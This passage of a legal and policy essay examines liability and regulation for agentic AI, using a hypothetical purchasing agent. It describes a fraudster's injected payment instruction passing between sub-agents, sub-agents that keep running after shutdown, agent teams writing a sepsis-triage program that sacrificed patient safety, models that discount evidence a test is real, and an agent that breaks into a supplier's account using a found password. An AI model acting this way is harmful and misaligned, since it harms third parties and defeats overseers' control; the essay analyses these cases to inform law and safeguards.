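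Crootof and colleagues describe many roles that people can have in such a system, including correcting errors, slowing things down, treating those affected with dignity and answering for the outcome. Each role needs different conditions. A recruiter who is supposed to catch wrongful rejections needs time and the applicants' files, while one who hears rejected applicants' complaints needs the power to change the decision. If the recruiter is there only to sign, the company has created what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Crootof and colleagues therefore want policymakers to regulate the whole arrangement of person and machine, not just require a person to be present.

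*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) supports this by classifying the ways such arrangements fail, many of which are outside the person's control. It argues that UK and EU law focus on certain arrangements that may not achieve what legislators want, and that poor rules lead to "scapegoating" of the person involved. *Humans Outside the Loop* would shift liability from the people in the loop to the people outside it, whose choices shape how safe and effective an AI product is. This seems right for the lamp maker's purchasing clerk, who did not decide to have 2,000 requests a day arrive on one screen.

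In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) questions the requirement for a human, contrasting the legal impulse to insist on one with evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care, transport and finance. Anthropic's experiment supports her view for the narrow task of spotting dangerous commands. It gives much weaker support for removing people from a company's buying or hiring decisions, which may have no clear right answer for an automated check to find. The check also missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, so a company that relied on it alone would need some other protection for its most important data.

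Anthropic advises against laws that require approval of every action, and favors asking whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells this software and so has a reason to want fewer interruptions, but its advice matches the legal scholarship on this point.

### When one system directs others

Suppose the purchasing system starts three sub-agents, one to search for suppliers, one to negotiate and one to pay. The manager sees a mistake and shuts the main system down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how the sub-agents may keep running, unseen, because they received no command to stop. The manager has then lost even the power to stop the work, but believes the shutdown succeeded. The remedies are fairly simple. Engineers can make a shutdown pass down the chain, give every sub-agent an expiry time and cap how many can run at once.

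A chain of agents is also harder to understand than a single system. Each sub-agent may keep a readable log, but the reasons for a purchase are spread across all the logs. If different companies supply the parts of the chain, the lamp maker may be unable to read some of the logs or stop some of the actions. For example, its stop button would not cancel a lorry that a haulier's own system had already booked in response to the order.

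Outsiders can exploit these handoffs. Suppose a fraudster posing as a supplier writes that the supplier's bank account has changed and that the deposit is due today. The search sub-agent has no permission to make payments, but it includes the message in its summary. The payment sub-agent receives the summary from another part of the same system, treats it as an instruction and pays. Security engineers would call the payment sub-agent a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Artzt and deVadoss describe the wider problem that later systems may treat an earlier error as fact and do something irreversible before anyone reviews the whole chain.

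Approval might not help here, because the manager may see only a request to pay a familiar supplier's deposit, with no sign that the account number came from an unverified email. *Risks and Controls* recommends giving each sub-agent only the permissions its task needs, and rechecking the authority for every sensitive act when it happens. The fraudster is to blame but may be impossible to find, and the lamp maker would probably still owe the real supplier its deposit.

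### Why a team can be less careful than its members

Chains can also go wrong when nobody is attacking them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agentic systems with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, a project manager split a programming job into eight parts for eight coders, who could not message one another. The experiment covered five of Anthropic's models, with about 30 runs of most combinations.

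One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it could not do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases would have cost an average of at least $1,445 a patient, even with no unnecessary treatment. The systems were given both goals and had to decide how much of each to give up.

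The teams gave up more safety than single systems did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, programs written by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than programs written by a single system. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five points or less with two weaker models. On another job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing its members alone or by testing the team on a different job.

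Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to "diffusion of responsibility", the psychologists' term for when bystanders each leave it to someone else to help. The sub-agents tended to stick to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single systems to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they had. Across the models, single systems scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job. When the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to about four points and was no longer statistically significant.

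This is good but not conclusive evidence for the explanation. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours and had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On the news job, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, having the coders review one another's work, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for the whole program and to make one coder the safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program. In a further test, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious projects. Adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command had a similar effect on the model with the clearest gap.

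These findings bear on foreseeability in a negligence claim. A company that divides a dangerous task among sub-agents, and gives none of them the job of checking the whole task, now has a published warning that this can go badly. The warning has limits, since the experiment used only Claude models and goals designed to conflict. The experiment also treated the single system's choice as the standard, but that choice will not always be the right balance between safety and cost.

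### Sub-agents with no record of authority

Anyone who tries to trace a chain of agents back to a person may find no record. A company that sets up a subsidiary has to register it, so outsiders can find out who its directors are. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that an agentic system can create sub-agents, or lasting copies of itself, without registering them or recording the authority under which they act. If every system starts five others, the first will have 155 below it after three generations.

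Access credentials show that a program may connect to a bank's computers, but not whom it acts for or whether that person allowed it to delegate. A human agent generally needs the principal's permission to delegate, because the principal chose that agent for the agent's own judgment. The paper argues that this reason may apply even more strongly to software, which can delegate faster than any principal could check.

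Its remedy is an elaborate system of registration. For the lamp maker, it would work roughly like this:

1. The company enters its purchasing system in an independent register, linked to the company as the responsible legal person.
2. It writes a mandate that software can read. The mandate might allow orders up to €5,000 and three sub-agents, none of which may make payments.
3. A program called a "legal interlock" compares each proposed act with the mandate. It then allows the act, refuses it, refers it to a person or forwards it to a central service for a decision.
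4. Each sub-agent gets its own entry before it first acts, linked to the system that created it and with no wider permissions.
5. If the company withdraws the main system's authority, every sub-agent loses its authority too.

Banks and sellers that take part would refuse to deal with unregistered systems. This is plausible, since the paper reports that some banks have already begun to block outside AI systems from customers' accounts.

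The paper lists several limits. A badly drafted mandate can do more harm than good, and the interlock does not constrain anything the mandate leaves out. Copies running on hardware outside the scheme would stay unregistered and could still deal with anyone who doesn't check for registration. The scheme records who approved an act without reading it, but does not prevent them from doing so. Simulations are under way to measure how much harm the scheme would prevent, but the results are not yet available.

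*Risks and Controls* gives a reason to doubt that a single company needs such elaborate measures internally. Mature technical standards can already link each sub-agent to a named owner, so if a link is missing, the company's own controls have failed. The case for a register is stronger between companies, because they have no widely trusted body to confirm whom an unfamiliar system represents. For example, a seller could consult the register when it receives an order from an unknown webmail address.

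The diagnosis also goes too far if it implies that no one can be held responsible for an unrecorded act. The tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline responsible for its chatbot without needing a register. A register also would not guarantee that the registered company could pay for the harm, or that its manager understood what the sub-agents were doing.

Referring difficult acts to a person brings back the problem of workload, because each new sub-agent can send more requests to the same manager. The paper's solution is to cap the total number of requests from the group of systems. If they exceed the cap, the interlock narrows what the group may do, or stops it from creating more sub-agents, until the manager has caught up. That would protect the manager's attention but slow the lamp maker's purchasing.

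## Proposed rules for agentic systems

Suppose the lamp maker's manager gives the purchasing system a week to find cheaper housings. On the third night it finds a supplier's staff password in an old email, signs in to the supplier's account on a large online marketplace and copies the prices that other customers pay. The supplier later spends €20,000 investigating the break-in. The manager neither ordered nor expected the break-in, nobody else intended it, and everyone who built and ran the system took reasonable care. Under present law the supplier would therefore struggle to recover its money from anyone. Proposals for new rules differ mainly in whether they place the duty on the software, on a new kind of legal person, or on the people and companies involved with the software.

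### Software that refuses illegal acts

*Law-Following AI* (O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) would place a duty on the software itself. A law-following system serves its user loyally but refuses to break the law, even if the user orders it to, without calculating whether breaking it would be profitable. The paper contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but treats the law as one more cost. In the test case, knowing the other customers' prices might save the lamp maker €2,000. If there is a 2% chance of discovery, which would cost the company €20,000, the expected cost is only €400, so a henchman would go ahead.

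The proposal covers only some laws and systems. O'Keefe and colleagues care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and about basic tort law. They think the case for a legal requirement is strongest when software exercises government power, because software built only to obey would carry out unlawful orders that human officials might refuse. They are unsure when to impose the requirement elsewhere, so it might not apply to a purchasing system, even though using a stranger's password is plainly a crime.

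A system with such duties would be what O'Keefe and colleagues call a "legal actor": the law would attribute actions to it and impose duties on it, but it would not need any rights. The law already separates rights from duties for small children, who have many rights and few duties. The clearest historical example of duties without rights is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention only to reject it as a model. They answer the objection that software is a tool by arguing that nobody blames the knife for a stabbing, but a knife that could recognise a murder and retract its blade could reasonably have a duty to do so.

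### How a duty can bind something that cannot be punished

A threat of punishment would not deter the purchasing system, so its developer would have to design it to obey the law, and the penalties would fall on people. O'Keefe and colleagues list several possible rules. One would require developers to take reasonable care that their systems are law-following, and another would make users liable for knowingly using a system that is not. Neither would help the supplier, because everyone was careful and nobody knew the system would break the law. Making deployers strictly liable for systems that are not law-following might help. But O'Keefe and colleagues expect even law-following systems to break the law occasionally, and they treat liability for those cases as a separate question. If the purchasing system had passed every test and then broken in once, the supplier might still get no compensation.

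A duty on the software could also make vicarious liability possible, since that requires a wrong, which software cannot commit at present. If the system owed the supplier a duty, a court could find a breach and hold the lamp maker liable even if the lamp maker was not at fault. Where the wrong requires intention, O'Keefe and colleagues would let courts look for a functional equivalent, such as a plan to reach a certain result. They would choose whichever test best protects the public, even if nobody can establish whether software has a mind.

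A legislature could get much the same result without giving software any duties. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would make developers of certain models strictly liable for some harms to third parties. It would apply when a model's actions would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human had done them. This is a simpler way to help the supplier, because the court can compare the software's actions with a person's without deciding what kind of entity the software is.

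O'Keefe and colleagues have good reasons for not relying on liability alone. Victims may never discover a break-in or may be unable to prove what caused their loss, and the company responsible may have no money. Governments are also immune from many lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require each system used for high-stakes government work to achieve a minimum score on a test of law-following before deployment. They are more cautious about a similar licence for private systems, because requiring one could hold back innovation and restrict personal freedom.

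### What a test would have to measure

Developers already test whether models refuse forbidden requests. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025. The model correctly refused between 85% and 99% of such requests and complied with between 71% and 85% of permitted ones. Wrongful refusals matter too, because a system that avoids breaking laws by refusing every request cannot do its job.

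The manager in the test case asked for nothing illegal, so a useful test would give the system a lawful goal, leave a stranger's password where the system could find it, and record what the system did over several days. Detecting rare failures would take many such runs. If a system broke the law as often as in Anthropic's first review, about once in 23,500 runs, an inspector who tried 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of seeing a violation, and would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance.

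The result would also depend on whether the system believed its situation was real. Anthropic's models had discounted evidence that their targets were real, and another model might obey the law only when it suspects a test. Inspectors would therefore have to keep checking systems after deployment, using logs of real runs.

### Vague, conflicting and unjust laws

Using someone else's password is clearly wrong, but it is harder to say whether a system may copy a public price list from a website whose terms forbid it. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that language models can already read statutes and court decisions with some reliability, and that a future system could consult a lawyer in hard cases. They might also allow it to take some legal risk.

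A small risk allowed at each step adds up over a long run. If a system may take any step that has at most a 5% chance of being illegal, a run with 40 steps at that limit will contain two illegal acts on average. A limit on the risk of the whole run would be safer than a limit on each step.

Perfect obedience to the law might still not be enough to prevent harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them with superhuman speed or on a vast scale. For example, if 500 firms' pricing systems each tracked the others' public prices and stopped undercutting them, customers would pay more. Yet the firms might have broken no law, because the usual rule against price-fixing requires an agreement.

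Countries' laws can also conflict, as when an American court orders a company to produce records that European data protection law forbids it to send. The company's lawyers can ask the court for time or a narrower order, but an AI system in the middle of a run would need a rule about which law comes first, or an instruction to stop and ask. *Law-Following AI* leaves open which laws a system should follow. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) are not meant to state a consensus.

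The most serious objection concerns unjust laws. A reader of *Law-Following AI 3*, one of O'Keefe's earlier forum posts, wrote that in the 1940s a law-following AI would have handed Jews over to the Nazis. O'Keefe gave a partial answer in a discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, writing that he did not want AI to follow all laws. The 2025 article adds that systems may need moral constraints as well as legal ones. A system that refuses illegal acts can also refuse legal but cruel ones. However, this does not help when the law requires the cruel act, such as reporting people in hiding.

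The article argues for law over values chosen by developers because elected legislatures have more legitimacy than AI companies, and because courts can settle disagreements about what the law means. This argument is persuasive in a working democracy, but much less so where the government controls both the legislature and the courts.

### Electronic persons

O'Keefe and colleagues take no position on legal personhood for AI, though they acknowledge that once software matters economically and legally, people may be tempted to give it rights as well as duties. The European Parliament had gone further in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

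In the test case, the supplier could then sue the purchasing system. It would probably win a judgment for €20,000, but the system would have no money to pay it. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, also objected in May 2017 that moving liability from the maker to the robot would remove the maker's reason to be careful. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality.

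In company law, separate legal persons can shield the people behind them. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued a man who allegedly ran his business through ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make the owner personally liable.

Supporters of personhood can reply that a legislature could require every electronic person to hold capital or insurance. It could also keep developers and deployers liable alongside the software, just as a director and a company can both be liable for a wrong the director personally commits. Keeping them liable would address the concern that personhood obscures human responsibility. Both rules are sensible, but the money would still come from the developer or the deployer, and a legislature could make them pay without creating a new person.

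### Companies run by algorithms

The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that American company law may already give software some of the benefits of personhood. In his scheme, someone sets up a limited liability company and signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a program decides. The founder then leaves, and the company continues with no human members. Matthew Scherer doubts that the statutes allow a company without members, but accepts that an AI system could effectively control a company. In another version, two companies own each other, so each has a member.

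Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, sees such companies mainly as a danger. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki argues that they would have their greatest advantage in crime, because the authorities would have no human controller to punish. A company's legal identity would also let the software trade and build up wealth without revealing that no person was in charge.

If a purchasing system ran inside one of these companies, the supplier could sue the company and take whatever was in the company's account. That is better than suing a program with no account, but the founder might have left almost nothing in it. A legislature could prevent this by requiring every company to name a human who controls it and is liable if its software breaks the law.

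### Rights that give software something to lose

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein defend limited rights for a different reason in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They are concerned with future systems that have lasting goals of their own and enough power to threaten people. They would give such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs, because a system that benefits from trade with people has a reason to avoid conflict with them.

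Their argument uses game theory. Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 3 to each side and open conflict 1, while a surprise attack gives the attacker 5 and the victim 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to conflict. If contract and property rights raise the value of peace to 6, a side with a peaceful partner does better by keeping the peace. But a side that expects an attack should still attack, so the rights help only if each side trusts the other to respect them.

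In the test case, a purchasing system that owned property could pay the supplier and might hesitate to risk its savings, but only if it valued them. The lamp maker's system does not, and building it to want money would create the conflict of interest that Kolt describes. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is therefore more relevant to a possible conflict with far more independent systems than to an unlawful act during an ordinary run.

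### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's bill would regulate companies that offer agentic systems to consumers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. Users could appoint a system to act for them on large online platforms, which would have to give it access on the same terms as the user. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, sees independent systems as a possible counterweight to the platforms, because such systems could find better deals and avoid manipulative designs.

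The discussion draft of 29 June, published as Senator Mark Warner's office's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), sets out the details. The user's authorisation must be documented, limited in scope and revocable. The duties formally apply to the software, as in *Law-Following AI*, but the provider must take reasonable measures to ensure that it complies. Among other things, the system must:

- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
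- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, or causing the user foreseeable harm;
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
- get the user's specific permission before it passes its authority to another company's AI system.

Terms of service could not waive these duties. The ban on self-dealing would cover some conduct by shadow principals, such as steering a user towards a retailer that pays the provider, at least if a court treated the provider's benefit as the system's own. Providers would also have to register with the FTC. NIST, the standards institute, would identify or write technical standards for limited and revocable credentials, checking a system's identity, and auditable records.

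The marketplace in the test case would count as a large platform if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in a month. The lamp maker may not qualify as a user, because the draft gives the right of delegation to "each end user" under a heading about individuals. If the draft applied, the break-in would breach the duty to meet the user's reasonable expectations. The log would record what happened, and the manager could withdraw the authorisation.

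None of this would compensate the supplier. The duties mostly protect the user, and the draft attributes violations to the provider when there is a "pattern or practice" of them, which one break-in probably is not. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't allocate losses from unauthorised acts or determine when a system can bind its user to a contract. The bill also doesn't address systems that control the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Assistant does, so Amazon and Perplexity could still argue over the Assistant even if the bill passed.

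The records would be more useful if they showed why the system acted. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research group Apollo Research, recommended that Congress also preserve systems' reasoning text, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

### Bills that followed the Hugging Face break-in

Other bills would make it easier to punish or sue the companies involved. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agentic systems. When he announced his plans, Hawley said that companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. That standard would cover a developer that restarted a test after ignoring clear warnings, but it would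 not help the supplier in the test case, where everyone took care.

The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The supplier is such a third party, but its chances of winning would depend on whether it still had to prove fault.

Two more bills concern prevention. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST publish standards and best practices for securing agentic systems, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). If it passed, a court could use the standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down or stop their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following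 OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office. That ability could matter in a catastrophe, but it won't help during a run of several days if nobody knows that anything is wrong.

The White House has preferred voluntary promises. According to Roll Call, AI executives signed a commitment in September to "layers of controls and audits", which President Trump called "morally binding". The commitment would not give the supplier grounds to sue anyone who broke it.

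### Who answers for the chain?

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a general rule for dividing responsibility among the companies in a chain. Whoever accepts an output and acts on it is responsible for doing so, because they could have refused. For example, a model may suggest using a password, but the software around it does not have to send the login request. Burgess places ultimate responsibility on the owner of that software, and final responsibility for using the whole service on the end user.

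This rule gives the supplier someone to sue, probably the lamp maker, and gives deployers a reason to block dangerous tool calls. But it fits poorly when the person at the end of the chain knows less about the risk than the developer does. Burgess allows the blame to shift if someone upstream was negligent, and imagines that the law might one day treat a system first as a minor and later as a responsible individual, but neither possibility would help a careful lamp maker today.

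### Compulsory insurance

Another proposal is compulsory insurance, usually modeled on motor insurance. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution also suggested requiring it for robots, with a fund for victims whose losses no policy covered. In 2020 the Parliament called for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable up to fixed limits and require them to insure against that liability. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive contained neither rule. In the United States, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for developers of dangerous AI systems.

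If break-ins like the one in the test case happened once in 20,000 runs and cost €20,000 each, the expected cost would be €1 a run. A company with 500 runs a year could then insure against them for €500 plus the insurer's costs and profit. The insurer could charge less if the company restricted the system's permissions or removed old passwords from its email. It could also compare claims across many customers, which would give it evidence that a single deployer lacks.

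One fault in a popular model can affect thousands of customers in the same week, whereas most car accidents happen independently. If an update caused break-ins at 1% of 10,000 insured companies, the insurer would face 100 claims at once, or €2 million at €20,000 each. A larger fault could bankrupt a small insurer, so a compulsory insurance scheme might need reinsurance or a public fund.

Liability insurance also pays only if the insured is liable. The supplier in the test case would get nothing from the lamp maker's policy unless another rule, such as strict liability, gave it a claim. Policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the insured. If courts treated a system's plan to break in as the company's own intention, the insurer might refuse to pay in the case the scheme was meant to cover. A statute could prevent this by applying the exclusion only when a human intended the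 wrongdoing.

### Consumer law when software does the buying

Much of consumer law tries to protect buyers by informing them. EU law requires online sellers to state the main features and total price before a purchase, and to label the order button so that customers know clicking it commits them to pay. These rules may fail to inform a user whose AI assistant does the buying, a weakness Christoph Busch identifies. The assistant may click a correctly labelled button while the user is asleep. According to The Regulatory Review, Busch also warns that hidden instructions on a web page could cause an assistant to buy something its user never wanted.

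Busch urges legislators to start designing consumer law that works for both humans and machines. Such a law could require sellers to publish prices and conditions in words that people can read and in a standard format that software can check. It could also ban text meant to manipulate shopping software, even if no human customer would see it.

Some existing rules don't depend on a person reading anything. A consumer in the EU can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, whether a person or an AI agent placed the order. There are exceptions, including hotel bookings for fixed dates. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than expected. An EU consumer would normally have no right to withdraw from that booking, so a rule requiring the assistant to confirm the price first would help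 more.

Consumer law protects buyers, so it would do little for the supplier whose account the purchasing system entered. It could help if the system had acted on hidden instructions that a rival placed on a product page, because the rival would then be an identifiable wrongdoer.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it settles in the test case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Law-following design | The system should refuse to use the password | Who pays if a well-tested system uses it anyway |
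| Strict liability, as in Rhode Island's bill | The developer probably pays, if the bill covers the model and the loss | Whether the deployer should share the cost |
| Electronic personhood | The supplier can sue the system | Where the money comes from |
| Salib and Goldstein's rights | A system with property could pay | Whether the system cares about losing it |
| AI AGENT Act | The user can see the records and withdraw permission | The supplier's loss |
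| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Companies and users answer for recklessness | Break-ins despite reasonable care |
| Burgess's rule | The software's owner answers for it | Whether that owner could have known the risk |
| Compulsory insurance | Money is available if someone is liable | Who is liable |
| Busch's consumer law | Little, unless a seller manipulated the system | Harm to anyone other than the buyer |

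Several of these proposals would work better together. Records help an insurer set its price, and a law-following design reduces claims. But when everyone was careful, the supplier recovers its €20,000 only if somebody is liable without fault. The developer could retrain the model for all its customers, while the lamp maker could have deleted the old email containing the password. A legislature could let the supplier claim the full amount from either company and let the two divide the cost afterwards, as EU product liability law does when several businesses are liable for the same damage.
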